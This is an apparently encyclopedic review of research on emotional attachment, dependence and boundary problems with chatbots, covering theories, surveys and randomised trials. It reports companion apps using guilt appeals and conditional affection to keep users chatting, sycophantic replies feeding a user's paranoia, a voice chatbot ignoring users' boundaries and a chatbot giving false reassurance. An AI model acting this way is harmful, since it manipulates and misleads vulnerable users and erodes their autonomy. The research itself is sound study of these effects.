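# Psychological entanglement with chatbots: the evidence on attachment, dependence and boundaries

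## What entanglement, attachment and dependence mean

Psychological entanglement is an informal term for when a person relies on a chatbot for comfort, judgement or a sense of who they are, and finds it hard to keep themselves separate from it or to stop using it. A chatbot, also called conversational AI, is a system that can hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best known.

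Entanglement can start with ordinary use, as in this invented composite case. Joan, a bookkeeper, uses a chatbot to word awkward emails to clients. One evening she pastes in a message from her brother and asks how to answer it. The reply is quick and kind, so the next night she asks about her brother again, and later about her marriage. Some months later, she rehearses her side of every quarrel in the chat and feels uneasy about any decision she has not discussed with it. When her husband asks what she wants for her birthday, her first impulse is to ask the chatbot. She knows throughout that the chatbot is software.

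Joan did not go looking for a companion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people formed relationships with general-purpose assistants unintentionally, while using them for work.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "psychological entanglement" has little scientific background. It appeared in a commentary in the magazine *Psychology Today*, which asked whether chatbots should carry warning labels like those on medicines. Briefly's *Do LLM Conversations Need a "Gray Box" Warning Label?*, a digest of that commentary, describes entanglement as users mistaking a chatbot's responses for genuine connection. It links the idea to people who came to believe that they were living in a simulation or had a spiritual bond with an AI. The word has since appeared in research frameworks, including *Recursive Entanglement Drift*,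 a set of hypotheses about long-term chatbot use that is not presented as a diagnosis.

Psychological entanglement is neither a diagnosis nor a validated construct. Researchers have not shown that the phrase describes a single condition, distinct from loneliness or heavy use, that a questionnaire could measure.

As a working definition, a person is psychologically entangled when their feelings, judgements or sense of self have come to depend on continued exchange with a chatbot, and they struggle to distinguish themselves from it. Dependence alone is not enough. An accountant who cannot finish a tax return without a chatbot depends on it, but she has no trouble distinguishing herself from it. The definition also requires no false belief about what the chatbot is. Briefly's wording makes such a belief central, which would exclude Joan.

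### What the software does

A current chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It builds a reply one word fragment at a time from the conversation so far. Memory features save notes or old transcripts and add parts of them to the user's next message, so a reply in June can mention a brother the user talked about in March. Developers also train the model on people's ratings of its replies. Raters tend to like agreement, which is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

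Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI use the same kind of model as assistants such as ChatGPT, but their makers design and market them differently. A companion app offers a continuing personal relationship, usually with a named character who plays a friend or romantic partner, while an assistant offers help with tasks. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that among Americans who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Those percentages cover all their chatbot use, including practical tasks, but they make it unlikely that personal use is confined to companion apps.

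### What users attribute and what makers design in

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA. It searched typed sentences for keywords and turned the user's own phrases into questions. A remark about the user's mother, for example, might prompt a request to hear more about the family. ELIZA did not understand language or people, but users credited it with empathy, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

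The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect to distinguish anthropomorphism from human-like design, which people conflate in everyday talk. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Human-like design, which the paper also calls anthropomimesis, is what makers put into a system to make it seem human, such as a name, a voice, first-person speech or expressions of emotion.

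Human-like design and users' tendency to attribute human qualities to a product don't always go together. ELIZA offered little beyond a name and a therapist's manner, but users still attributed human qualities to it. A telephone menu with a first name and a cheerful recorded voice has plenty of human-like design, yet hardly any caller thinks it cares. The distinction matters for reducing dependence because users' tendency can remain after a company removes human-like features from its product.

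Scholars disagree about whether modern chatbots have made the ELIZA effect obsolete. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long dialogue with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a more durable impression isn't evidence that it is correct, since better performance might simply make the effect stronger. They compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds, and suspect that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to stop it.

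Users also come to chatbots with expectations from other people. One source is media framing, the choice of words, labels and storylines that news, marketing and online posts use to present chatbots. Grammar alone can frame a chatbot. Freire and colleagues observe that "ChatGPT says" already presents the program as a speaker.

### From anthropomorphism to addiction

Several established ideas are similar to entanglement, and writers on chatbots often fail to distinguish them. The easiest way to tell them apart is to look at cases that fit one idea but not a similar one.

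People can anthropomorphise a chatbot without having a relationship with it. A man might grumble that the chatbot is in a mood today, then close the window and forget about it. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. A user may attribute a good deal of agency to a chatbot without supposing that it feels anything.

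A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional tie. The idea comes from research on broadcast audiences, where a viewer may feel that she knows a newsreader who has never heard of her. These feelings can be strong. In *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) recall a YouTube video diary of the mid-2000s whose followers turned on the actress when they learned that the diarist was fictional. Chatbots differ from newsreaders because they answer back, but Maeda and Quan-Haase argue that turn-taking, paraphrase and follow-up questions create an illusion of reciprocity, since the system does not share the user's situation or grasp what the exchange is about. They add that the tie need not involve delusion, because a user may play along out of politeness or for fun. Someone who enjoys a daily chat with a named character and feels that it knows him, but never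 turns to it when he is upset and doesn't mind when the service is down, has a parasocial tie but not an attachment.

Attachment is a stricter concept, which comes from the psychiatrist John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers. Psychologists recognise it by four functions. The person seeks closeness to the other (proximity seeking), turns to them for comfort when distressed (safe haven), explores more boldly because they are there to return to (secure base), and suffers when they are separated (separation distress). With a chatbot, that could mean opening the app just to feel near it, going to it after a bad day, facing a job interview more calmly because one can report back afterwards, and grieving when the company retires the character. Someone who finds comfort in a chatbot but feels nothing when it is gone has a habit, which may be useful, rather than an attachment.

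None of this is harmful in itself. A widower might show all four functions and still sing in a choir, and if the app failed for a weekend, he might be sad and call his sister. He is attached to the chatbot but not emotionally dependent on it. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings, to a degree that is hard to control or causes distress. Bengio and colleagues describe a more severe form, marked by craving, submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings.

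Emotional dependence can be intense and still take up little time. A student who cannot make a difficult phone call without five minutes of reassurance from a chatbot, and who panics if it is offline, is emotionally dependent even if her coursework, friendships and sleep are in order. Use is problematic when the person cannot control it, when it crowds out other things, or when it continues despite harm. This can happen without any need for comfort, as when someone writes stories with a chatbot until four in the morning for three weeks and misses shifts because of it.

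If that person then deletes the app and feels no pull to return, few clinicians would call it addiction. The word implies a lasting pattern, with signs such as tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research documenting these signs in chatbot users, along with disrupted schoolwork and sleep. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases has no entry for chatbots, but it recognises gaming disorder, which requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite harm, normally for at least a year.

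Addiction and entanglement can also occur separately. A man who has deleted a companion app four times and reinstalled it within a week each time may be addicted to the stories but still sure of who he is. Joan may be entangled even if she spends only twenty minutes a day on it.

### When reliance becomes too much

These definitions don't settle how much comfort from a chatbot is too much. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether people accepted output that was wrong or harmful. Emotional support has no such test. They therefore look at how the user relies on the chatbot, and call it overreliance when the reliance becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. They treat harm as a separate matter, which has to be established from what happens to the user.

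Their data support distinguishing overreliance from harm. In 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, with pure role-play excluded, they found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% and visible harm in 10.5%. The second figure misses any harm that never came up in the chat, and people who donate their logs may not be typical users. Even so, counting signs of overreliance would be a poor way to estimate how many people were harmed.

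Questionnaires have a related weakness. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared whether young adults considered themselves dependent on AI with their answers on existing scales. When asked whether they always needed chatbots to be available, those who considered themselves dependent gave a median answer of 2.5 on a five-point scale, and the others gave 1. The two groups answered differently, but a researcher who counted only people who agreed with the item would miss many who feel dependent.

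### Four kinds of boundary problem

The second half of the working definition is the struggle to keep user and chatbot apart. This report calls the failure of a limit between them a boundary problem. The product, the user's habits or both may be at fault, and any of four limits can fail.

One limit concerns the chatbot's role. Someone who began using a chatbot as a helper or friend may start to receive messages that present it as needing care. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of companion users, includes a participant whose companion constantly sent messages asking her to reassure it of her love. Such messages invite role-taking, in which the user treats the chatbot as having needs they must meet.

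Another boundary is the one between a person's own thoughts and someone else's. Joan's hesitation over her birthday is a mild case of that boundary blurring. In an extreme case, a user can no longer distinguish their own voice from the AI's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, treats this as one of the signs of an "enmeshed" identity.

People also tell a chatbot to drop a subject or stop steering a story in some direction, but the chatbot continues or soon starts again. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, users described setting limits that did not reliably hold, so they had to correct the system repeatedly.

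The last is the freedom to leave, whether for the evening or for good. A chatbot's messages can pressure the user to stay. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reported companion chatbots that called the relationship irreplaceable and made their love conditional on how much the user put into it.

### How many people use chatbots this way

The newest figures come from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gault (2026) reported in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

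Estimates for American adults appear very inconsistent at first. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts chatbot use for companionship at 4% and for emotional support or advice at 10%. Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's estimate was 27% of adult internet users.

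Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. The 27% includes anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common being entertainment. Only 20% of that group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's number. A better estimate for companionship in the ordinary sense is therefore about one American adult in 20 or 25.

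None of these surveys counted entangled users. The closest measure comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, which asked its broad group how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. 24% said they would miss it a lot, and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

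## Theories of how a bond with a chatbot tightens

Joan began with work emails and never set out to form a bond, so a theory of entanglement has to explain how a bond can grow out of ordinary use. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The first is based on the comfort that people seek and give in close relationships, the second on beliefs that a user and a chatbot reinforce in each other, the third on whom the user believes when accounts conflict, and the fourth on the work that users put into making a companion feel real. All four could be true of the same person, but they make different predictions, and none has had a decisive test.

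### Comfort and the urge to give care

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) starts from attachment theory, which holds that stress activates an inborn system that drives people towards someone who seems reliable or protective. De Freitas argues that a companion app can take that person's place, and that its users show all four markers psychologists use to recognise attachment.

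He goes further and calls companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they draw out attachment behaviour unusually strongly. He attributes this to a combination of seven features. A companion responds to the user, seems to understand feelings, is available at any hour, appears to have an inner life, affirms what the user feels, doesn't judge, and behaves in ways that make people want to look after it. In his comparison, only companions have all seven. A treasured object has only availability. Pets lack the apparent empathy and the validation. Human partners offer both, but they aren't always available and they sometimes judge.

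The evidence he cites supports the word "hyper" mainly when chatbots are compared with other technology. Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their friends, but not closer than to a family member, and they expected to mourn a pet more than the companion. A pet has fewer of the seven features, so the strength of a bond can't depend only on how many of them the other party has.

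Attachment theory also describes a caregiving system, which motivates people to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed. De Freitas thinks companion apps can capture this system too. Suppose a woman is about to close the app for the night and her companion writes that it will be lonely without her, a kind of guilt appeal that an audit has found in several apps. If she leaves, she gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a figure that appears to need her, which De Freitas calls a "double whammy". His account would explain role-taking. It also suggests another way for companions to displace people, because the care she might have given to a friend goes to the app. He expects adolescents and older people who have lost family or pets to be especially vulnerable.

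Unreliable comfort may tighten the bond further. When a caregiver responds inconsistently, some people become anxious about the relationship and seek reassurance more intensely, a response psychologists call hyperactivation. De Freitas suggests that an abrupt update to a companion chatbot could have this effect on its users.

He offers two predictions that would test the caregiving account:

- If researchers make some users more attached, for instance by personalising the companion or having them confide in it repeatedly, guilt appeals should prolong those users' chats more than other people's.
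- Feeling responsible for the companion, or guilty about leaving it, should help explain why companion use goes with withdrawal from people, even after researchers allow for how much comfort users seek from it.

The first prediction would fail if guilt appeals prolonged chats equally for attached and unattached users. That could easily happen, because the appeals prolonged chats in a general-population sample, where most people presumably had no companion chatbot to lose. The second would fail if, after accounting for comfort-seeking, guilt and responsibility did not help explain why users stay away from other people. Caregiving might then be common among users without keeping them away from others.

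### Beliefs that grow in conversation

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) is about beliefs. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The paper uses the term as a comparison, without claiming that a chatbot literally believes anything.

Their loop begins with training, which makes the chatbot sycophantic. When a user brings it a worry, the chatbot adapts to the wording and mood of the conversation and restates the worry in fluent, confident prose. The user, who already tends to notice whatever fits his fears, takes the reply as a second opinion. He comes back with a firmer version of the worry, which becomes part of the text the chatbot uses to produce its next reply.

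Both the worry itself and the user's sense that the chatbot understands him can grow in this way. Feeling understood makes him less likely to doubt what the chatbot tells him next. Dohnány and colleagues use the term "companionship-reinforcing behaviours" for whatever encourages this sense of a relationship. These include sycophancy, human-like features, replies that deepen the user's isolation, and attempts to prolong a chat beyond the original question. If the user sees less of his friends as a result, fewer people have a chance to tell him he is wrong.

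To test whether such a loop could occur, the researchers had copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, talk to each other. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia. Another played a chatbot with one of six styles, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and another copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. The user's rating predicted the chatbot's next rating (a regression coefficient of 0.450), and the chatbot's rating predicted the user's (0.374). Both results held after the researchers controlled for the pairing of characters, the point in the conversation and each side's own earlier ratings.

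The study had no human participants, and the researchers told some of the chatbots to feed paranoia, as a stand-in for what they think long use might produce. The result supports the claim that a suspicious user and a chatbot that feeds paranoia can push each other further into it. The simulation could not test whether ordinary chatbots come to behave this way.

It is also unclear how much human-likeness contributes. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of a general-knowledge task in which seeing the chatbot as intelligent predicted belief change better than seeing it as conscious did. If the same holds for personal worries, a company could remove a chatbot's name and expressions of feeling and still leave much of its influence on beliefs intact.

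The model would be refuted if records of real conversations showed that people's worries grew just as fast with a chatbot that disagreed with them. The cause would then lie elsewhere, perhaps in an illness that was already developing. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the loop is.

### Whose correction counts

*Recursive Entanglement Drift* is more concerned with what happens when somebody else disagrees. McCarty, in *How AI ‘Distorts’ Reality for Users*, names the researcher behind the framework as Anastasia Goudy Ruane. She describes three stages:

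1. **Symbolic mirroring.** The chatbot's replies organise the user's own interpretation of events and validate it.
2. **Boundary dissolution.** The user stops treating the chatbot as a tool and starts treating it as a partner, a therapist, a spiritual guide or an authority on what is true.
3. **Reality drift.** The story that has come out of the conversations becomes increasingly resistant to correction from outside.

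Ruane calls the central mechanism arbitration shift. Everyone has to arbitrate between conflicting accounts, as when a friend remembers a quarrel differently. Ruane proposes that as users come to work out what is real with the chatbot, they increasingly settle such conflicts in favour of the version from the chat.

She offers this only as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. An earlier version, *The Entanglement Spiral* (2025), relied on one person's coding of public reports about six incidents between 2021 and 2025. Incidents like these tend to reach the news because they ended badly. The sample would miss someone who enjoyed the mirroring for a month and then got bored, so the six cases can't show how often one stage leads to the next.

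A proper test would follow ordinary users and record what they do when the chatbot and someone they know disagree. It would count against the hypothesis if heavy users sided with the chatbot no more often after a year than in their first week, or if they had already stopped trusting other people before they started using it.

### The missed lunch

Every conversation in the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues opened with the same message from a user whose team had not invited them to lunch. The user said it felt intentional and wondered whether they were overthinking it. Suppose a man called Daniel sends this message to a real chatbot.

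On the *folie à deux* account, Daniel's doubt matters most. The chatbot sympathises and asks whether anything similar has happened before. Daniel remembers a meeting that was moved without anyone telling him. He describes it in his second message but no longer mentions that he may be overthinking. The chatbot now has two incidents to work from and little sign of doubt, so it refers to a pattern in its next reply. Ten messages later, Daniel is asking what his team has against him.

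The next day a colleague tells Daniel that the lunch was a last-minute idea and that he was on the phone when everyone left. On Ruane's account, Daniel's response to this explanation is what matters. In his first week with the chatbot, he would probably believe her and feel a little foolish. After months of using the chatbot to interpret what happens at the office, he might ask it whether her explanation is plausible and trust its answer over her word.

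Either process could happen without the other. Daniel might talk himself into near-certainty in one evening but still trust his colleague enough to drop the idea as soon as she explains. Or his suspicions might stay mild for a year while he gradually comes to accept what colleagues tell him only after the chatbot has endorsed it.

The remedies differ as well. A chatbot that questioned Daniel's interpretation would interrupt the growth of his belief, but it might do nothing for his habit of deferring to it. If he believed his colleagues only when a sensible chatbot agreed with them, he would still be relying on the chatbot to tell him what is real. The two problems would be hard to tell apart in a clinic. Dohnány and colleagues suggest asking patients whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned, and how that affected their confidence, but a patient with either problem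 could answer yes to the first question.

The loop can also run in reverse, because much of its direction comes from Daniel. Chatbots tend to give in too easily when users challenge them, so if he accepted his colleague's explanation and told the chatbot so, it would probably abandon the pattern at once.

### Intimacy that users build themselves

Daniel steers his chatbot without meaning to, but some users do it deliberately. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, recruited from a Chinese-language online community. Its members share guides to writing prompts, compare their partners' personality settings and mark relationship milestones. When an update seems to change a partner's character, they work out together what happened.

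Pang and colleagues describe this intimacy as a self-referential feedback loop, in which users help create the authenticity they feel. In a hypothetical example, a woman writes a description of the partner she would like, patient and slightly sarcastic, and tells the chatbot about her day. The reply draws on both, so it suits her unusually well, and she feels known partly because of what she wrote herself. She then confides more and refines the description, and later replies suit her even better.

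Earlier research that Pang and colleagues review found that users can experience a relationship with a chatbot as genuine while acknowledging that the chatbot is artificial. Reminding them of this might therefore not loosen the bond.

One participant, four months into her relationship, had been afraid of losing her chatbot partner because of the platform's rules. The chatbot comforted her by saying that nothing bad could happen to them. It had no control over the rules, but she still included its assurance in her explanation of why their love was endless.

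Pang and colleagues propose that a chatbot offers so little friction that it intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it, which they call the AI Amplifier Effect. If so, the same loop could help one person and harm another. As it stands, the idea is hard to refute because it fits both users who get better and users who get worse. A fair test would measure users' emotional states before they start and use them to predict who will benefit.

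The loop itself is easier to test. Researchers could have some people design their own companion and give others one that a stranger designed. If both groups grew equally close to their companions, the user's own investment would not be what creates the bond. The interviews can't settle this because all 30 participants were in relationships that had lasted, so the sample left out people who wrote a careful persona and felt nothing.

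### Does the bond amount to attachment?

The main objection to De Freitas comes from a critical review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the reviewers examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025, ten of them peer-reviewed. They compared what each study had measured with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. They concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

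The review does not present its 12 studies as exhaustive, and its sources had to be rechecked because the original search records had not survived. The 12 studies did not establish attachment, but that is weak evidence that attachment is absent.

De Freitas and the reviewers both use a survey of student Replika users, most of whom were lonely and felt supported by the app. De Freitas counts it as evidence of a safe haven, because 3% of the students volunteered that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. If the reports are accurate, that is an important benefit, but whether it indicates attachment depends on the standard of proof.

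*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) sets a strict standard for attachment, based on the work of the psychologist Mary Ainsworth. She called a tie an affectional bond if it lasts, matters emotionally and concerns one particular figure, whom the person wants to be near and is distressed to lose. It becomes an attachment only if that figure is also a safe haven and a secure base. Khan and Blagrove want researchers to demonstrate both functions through behaviour, because questionnaires measure only what people perceive. The questionnaires also differ from one another, and even the two called the AI Attachment Scale have different factor structures.

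By this standard, some of De Freitas's four markers are stronger evidence than others. For closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, some of whom kept it open while they worked. They evidently wanted it near, but habit could produce the same pattern, and Khan and Blagrove warn against inferring attachment from time spent. Replika users rated the app above friends, but this finding doesn't extend to general assistants, since ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT below every human relationship.

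Distress at separation has the best support. Users have described grief after updates changed their companions, and Khan and Blagrove accept such reports as signs of an affectional bond. They also mention bomb-disposal operators who turned down an identical replacement robot because they wanted their own repaired. These operators cared about a particular machine, but nothing suggests that they went to it for comfort, so grief alone does not establish attachment.

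The evidence that companions provide a safe haven is mixed. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support, so some people probably turn to them when upset. Much of De Freitas's other evidence is about feeling better after a chat, which doesn't require attachment. In one experiment, a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. The evidence would be more convincing if frightened, ill or exhausted users chose their own companion over other available comfort, and calmed down faster with it than with an unfamiliar chatbot.

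De Freitas calls the secure-base evidence the most tentative of the four. He cites a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not. He also notes that 18% of the teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. But practice can be useful without attachment. Few of the studies compare a companion's effects with those of other kinds of support.

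On this evidence, some companion users have affectional bonds, but it is premature to say that they show all four markers of attachment. Better studies could still prove De Freitas right. Khan and Blagrove see no theoretical reason to rule out machines as attachment figures, and they cite research concluding that believers' relationships with God meet the criteria for attachment.

The other accounts do not depend on whether companions produce attachment. A guilt appeal can work on someone who gets no sense of security from a companion, and neither the feedback loops nor arbitration shift requires attachment. Hyper attachment is the claim most at risk, because researchers can't show that companions produce unusually strong attachment until they have shown that companions produce attachment at all.

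*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes a problem narrower than addiction, which is difficulty adapting when one particular relationship with an AI changes or ends. It hypothesizes that this inflexibility predicts lasting distress beyond what general dependence on AI would predict. If this is correct, a person whose use was never out of control could still be in serious difficulty when the company replaces the companion.

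## Experiments that make a chatbot seem more or less human

Theories of the bond between users and chatbots differ on how much it matters that a chatbot seems human. Human-likeness plays a large part in De Freitas's account and a smaller one in the *folie à deux* account. Surveys can't settle the question, because lonely people may choose more human-like chatbots in the first place. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots that seem more or less human and comparing how dependent each group becomes.

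A good test would vary only how human the chatbot seems, keep everyone's chatting time equal and last long enough for dependence to develop. None of the trials below does all three.

### Voice and text over four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as part of a wider project that also analysed ChatGPT use. The researchers asked 981 participants, whose average age was 40, to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

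The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining one of three ways of chatting with one of three kinds of conversation. Some people typed to ordinary ChatGPT. Others spoke to a neutral voice, instructed to be professional, or to an engaging voice, instructed to be more responsive and expressive in both what it said and how it sounded. Within each group, some people talked about whatever they liked. Others received a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

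Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4
- socialising with family, friends and other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, including distress at separation, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, from 1 to 5

At the same amount of daily use, people who used the engaging voice, which was meant to be the most human-like version, ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed. If human-likeness deepened dependence, they should have ended up the most dependent. The regression coefficient was −0.11 for the engaging voice and −0.07 for the neutral one. Both voice groups were also a little less lonely than the text group (−0.03 and −0.04) and had slightly less problematic use (−0.04 and −0.03).

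These differences are small, and participants showed little dependence, with an average score of 1.45 a week into the trial, where 1 is the minimum. Fang and colleagues adjusted the final scores for that early measurement, so the result would leave out part of any difference that a voice made in the first week.

People typed to the chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, but they talked to the neutral voice for 5.56 minutes and to the engaging voice for 6.16. Those who spent longer scored worse on all four outcomes, with coefficients of 0.10 for dependence, 0.04 for problematic use, 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising. The voices' advantage over text shrank among heavier users, and heavy users of the neutral voice even socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

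The researchers assigned the voices and topics, but participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. The link between longer use and worse scores is therefore a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, and it doesn't establish that cutting people's minutes would help them. For example, a man whose marriage broke down during the trial might have seen less of his friends, felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for 25 minutes a night, and limiting him to five minutes might not have made him any less lonely.

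The good result for the voices is also harder to interpret because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Comparing people at equal daily use leaves out any effect a voice has by keeping them talking longer. If the extra time does harm, the comparison makes the voices look safer than they are.

Text was not clearly less human-like than voice. Automated classifiers found empathetic responses in 47% of the text chatbot's messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves when they typed. Fang and colleagues suggest that text may let users imagine whatever voice and personality suits them. But the classifiers also found that the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text, for instance by missing signs that users were uncomfortable or needed space. The researchers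 think this may be partly because voice chat cuts people off before they have put a thought together.

The results for conversation topics were also counterintuitive. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06). Among heavy users, impersonal topics, such as the history of technology, were associated with more dependence (0.05). Joan's emotional bond also began with impersonal conversations, about invoices and clients.

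Across all nine conditions, participants were a little less lonely after four weeks and socialised a little less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and a change of season could have had the same effect. A 21-day trial of a companion chatbot did include a comparison group, which played word games instead.

### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

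A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, came closer to a direct test. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Because the researchers set the length of the conversations, participants had much less control over how much they used the chatbot.

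The researchers varied a trait they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotion and claims to have had personal experiences. It also reveals more about itself as the conversations go on and acts as though it were invested in the user.

The researchers controlled these traits with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained another list, the vector, to shift those numbers towards relationship-seeking replies. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, subtracting it makes the model colder, and multiplying it by a fraction first makes the change smaller. A user is far less likely to talk a chatbot out of this kind of change than out of a written instruction. The trial used five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1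 (the warmest and most sociable version).

Relationship-seeking raised all four markers of attachment that the researchers measured. On 100-point scales, people who had the warmer versions felt about 10 points more understood than people who had the colder ones, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also scored 2 to 3 points higher on reliance on the chatbot and on comfort with telling it personal things. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was almost 6 points higher.

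This is the best evidence that human-like presentation can deepen a bond. It doesn't show attachment in the strict sense, because the researchers measured separation distress by a weekly rating of sadness about conversations ending. As a behavioural measure, they also asked participants at the end whether they wanted to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. A moderately warm chatbot got the most goodbyes, but the warmer versions got no more on average than the colder ones, because the coldest version got a surprising number. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

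Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The median model from 2025 scored +0.28, closer to the peak than to neutral.

In the first session, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, and their sadness rose faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the way people can go on wanting something, such as a drug or a slot machine, after they have stopped liking it much. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about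 to lose daily access to the chatbot, and sadness rose with the colder versions too.

Liking fell and sadness rose in 23% of participants, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile. About one extra person fit this profile for every 23 who used the warmer versions instead of the colder ones. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer version, there was one extra for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a colder version. The profile describes the direction of the two trends, so someone could fit it while feeling only slightly sad at the end and having no trouble stopping.

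The trial also assigned some people to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to debate British policy. Emotional conversation raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a relationship-seeking chatbot did. This seems to contradict the MIT trial by Fang and colleagues, in which personal topics were associated with less dependence, but the two trials compared different things. The comparison group in the MIT trial could talk about anything, including their feelings. Kirk and colleagues also counted people as reliant if they wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions or acted on its advice, both of which come more naturally after talking about a divorce than about housing policy.

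Four weeks with a warmer chatbot made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness or social connection. Participants felt slightly better straight after each conversation, but this effect shrank as the weeks passed. If the warmer versions did harm, these scales did not detect it in a month among ordinary adults.

The strongest effect was on whether people saw the chatbot as a friend or a tool. The warmer versions moved users about 14 points towards "friend", though on average they still placed it nearer to "tool". After the month, those users were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, though a single conversation had no such effect.

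### A name, an emoji and six countries

Relationship-seeking combines human-likeness with affection. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, partly separated the two. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes, then asked what had made it seem human or not. People most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked about it.

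In a second experiment, the researchers built four chatbots and tested them on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The chatbots differed in how human-like their presentation was and how sociable they were. The human-like versions had a local first name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of their replies, while the machine-like versions had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral manner. The sociable versions showed more warmth and empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Each person chatted with one of the four about everyday subjects such as food, knowing it was a language model.

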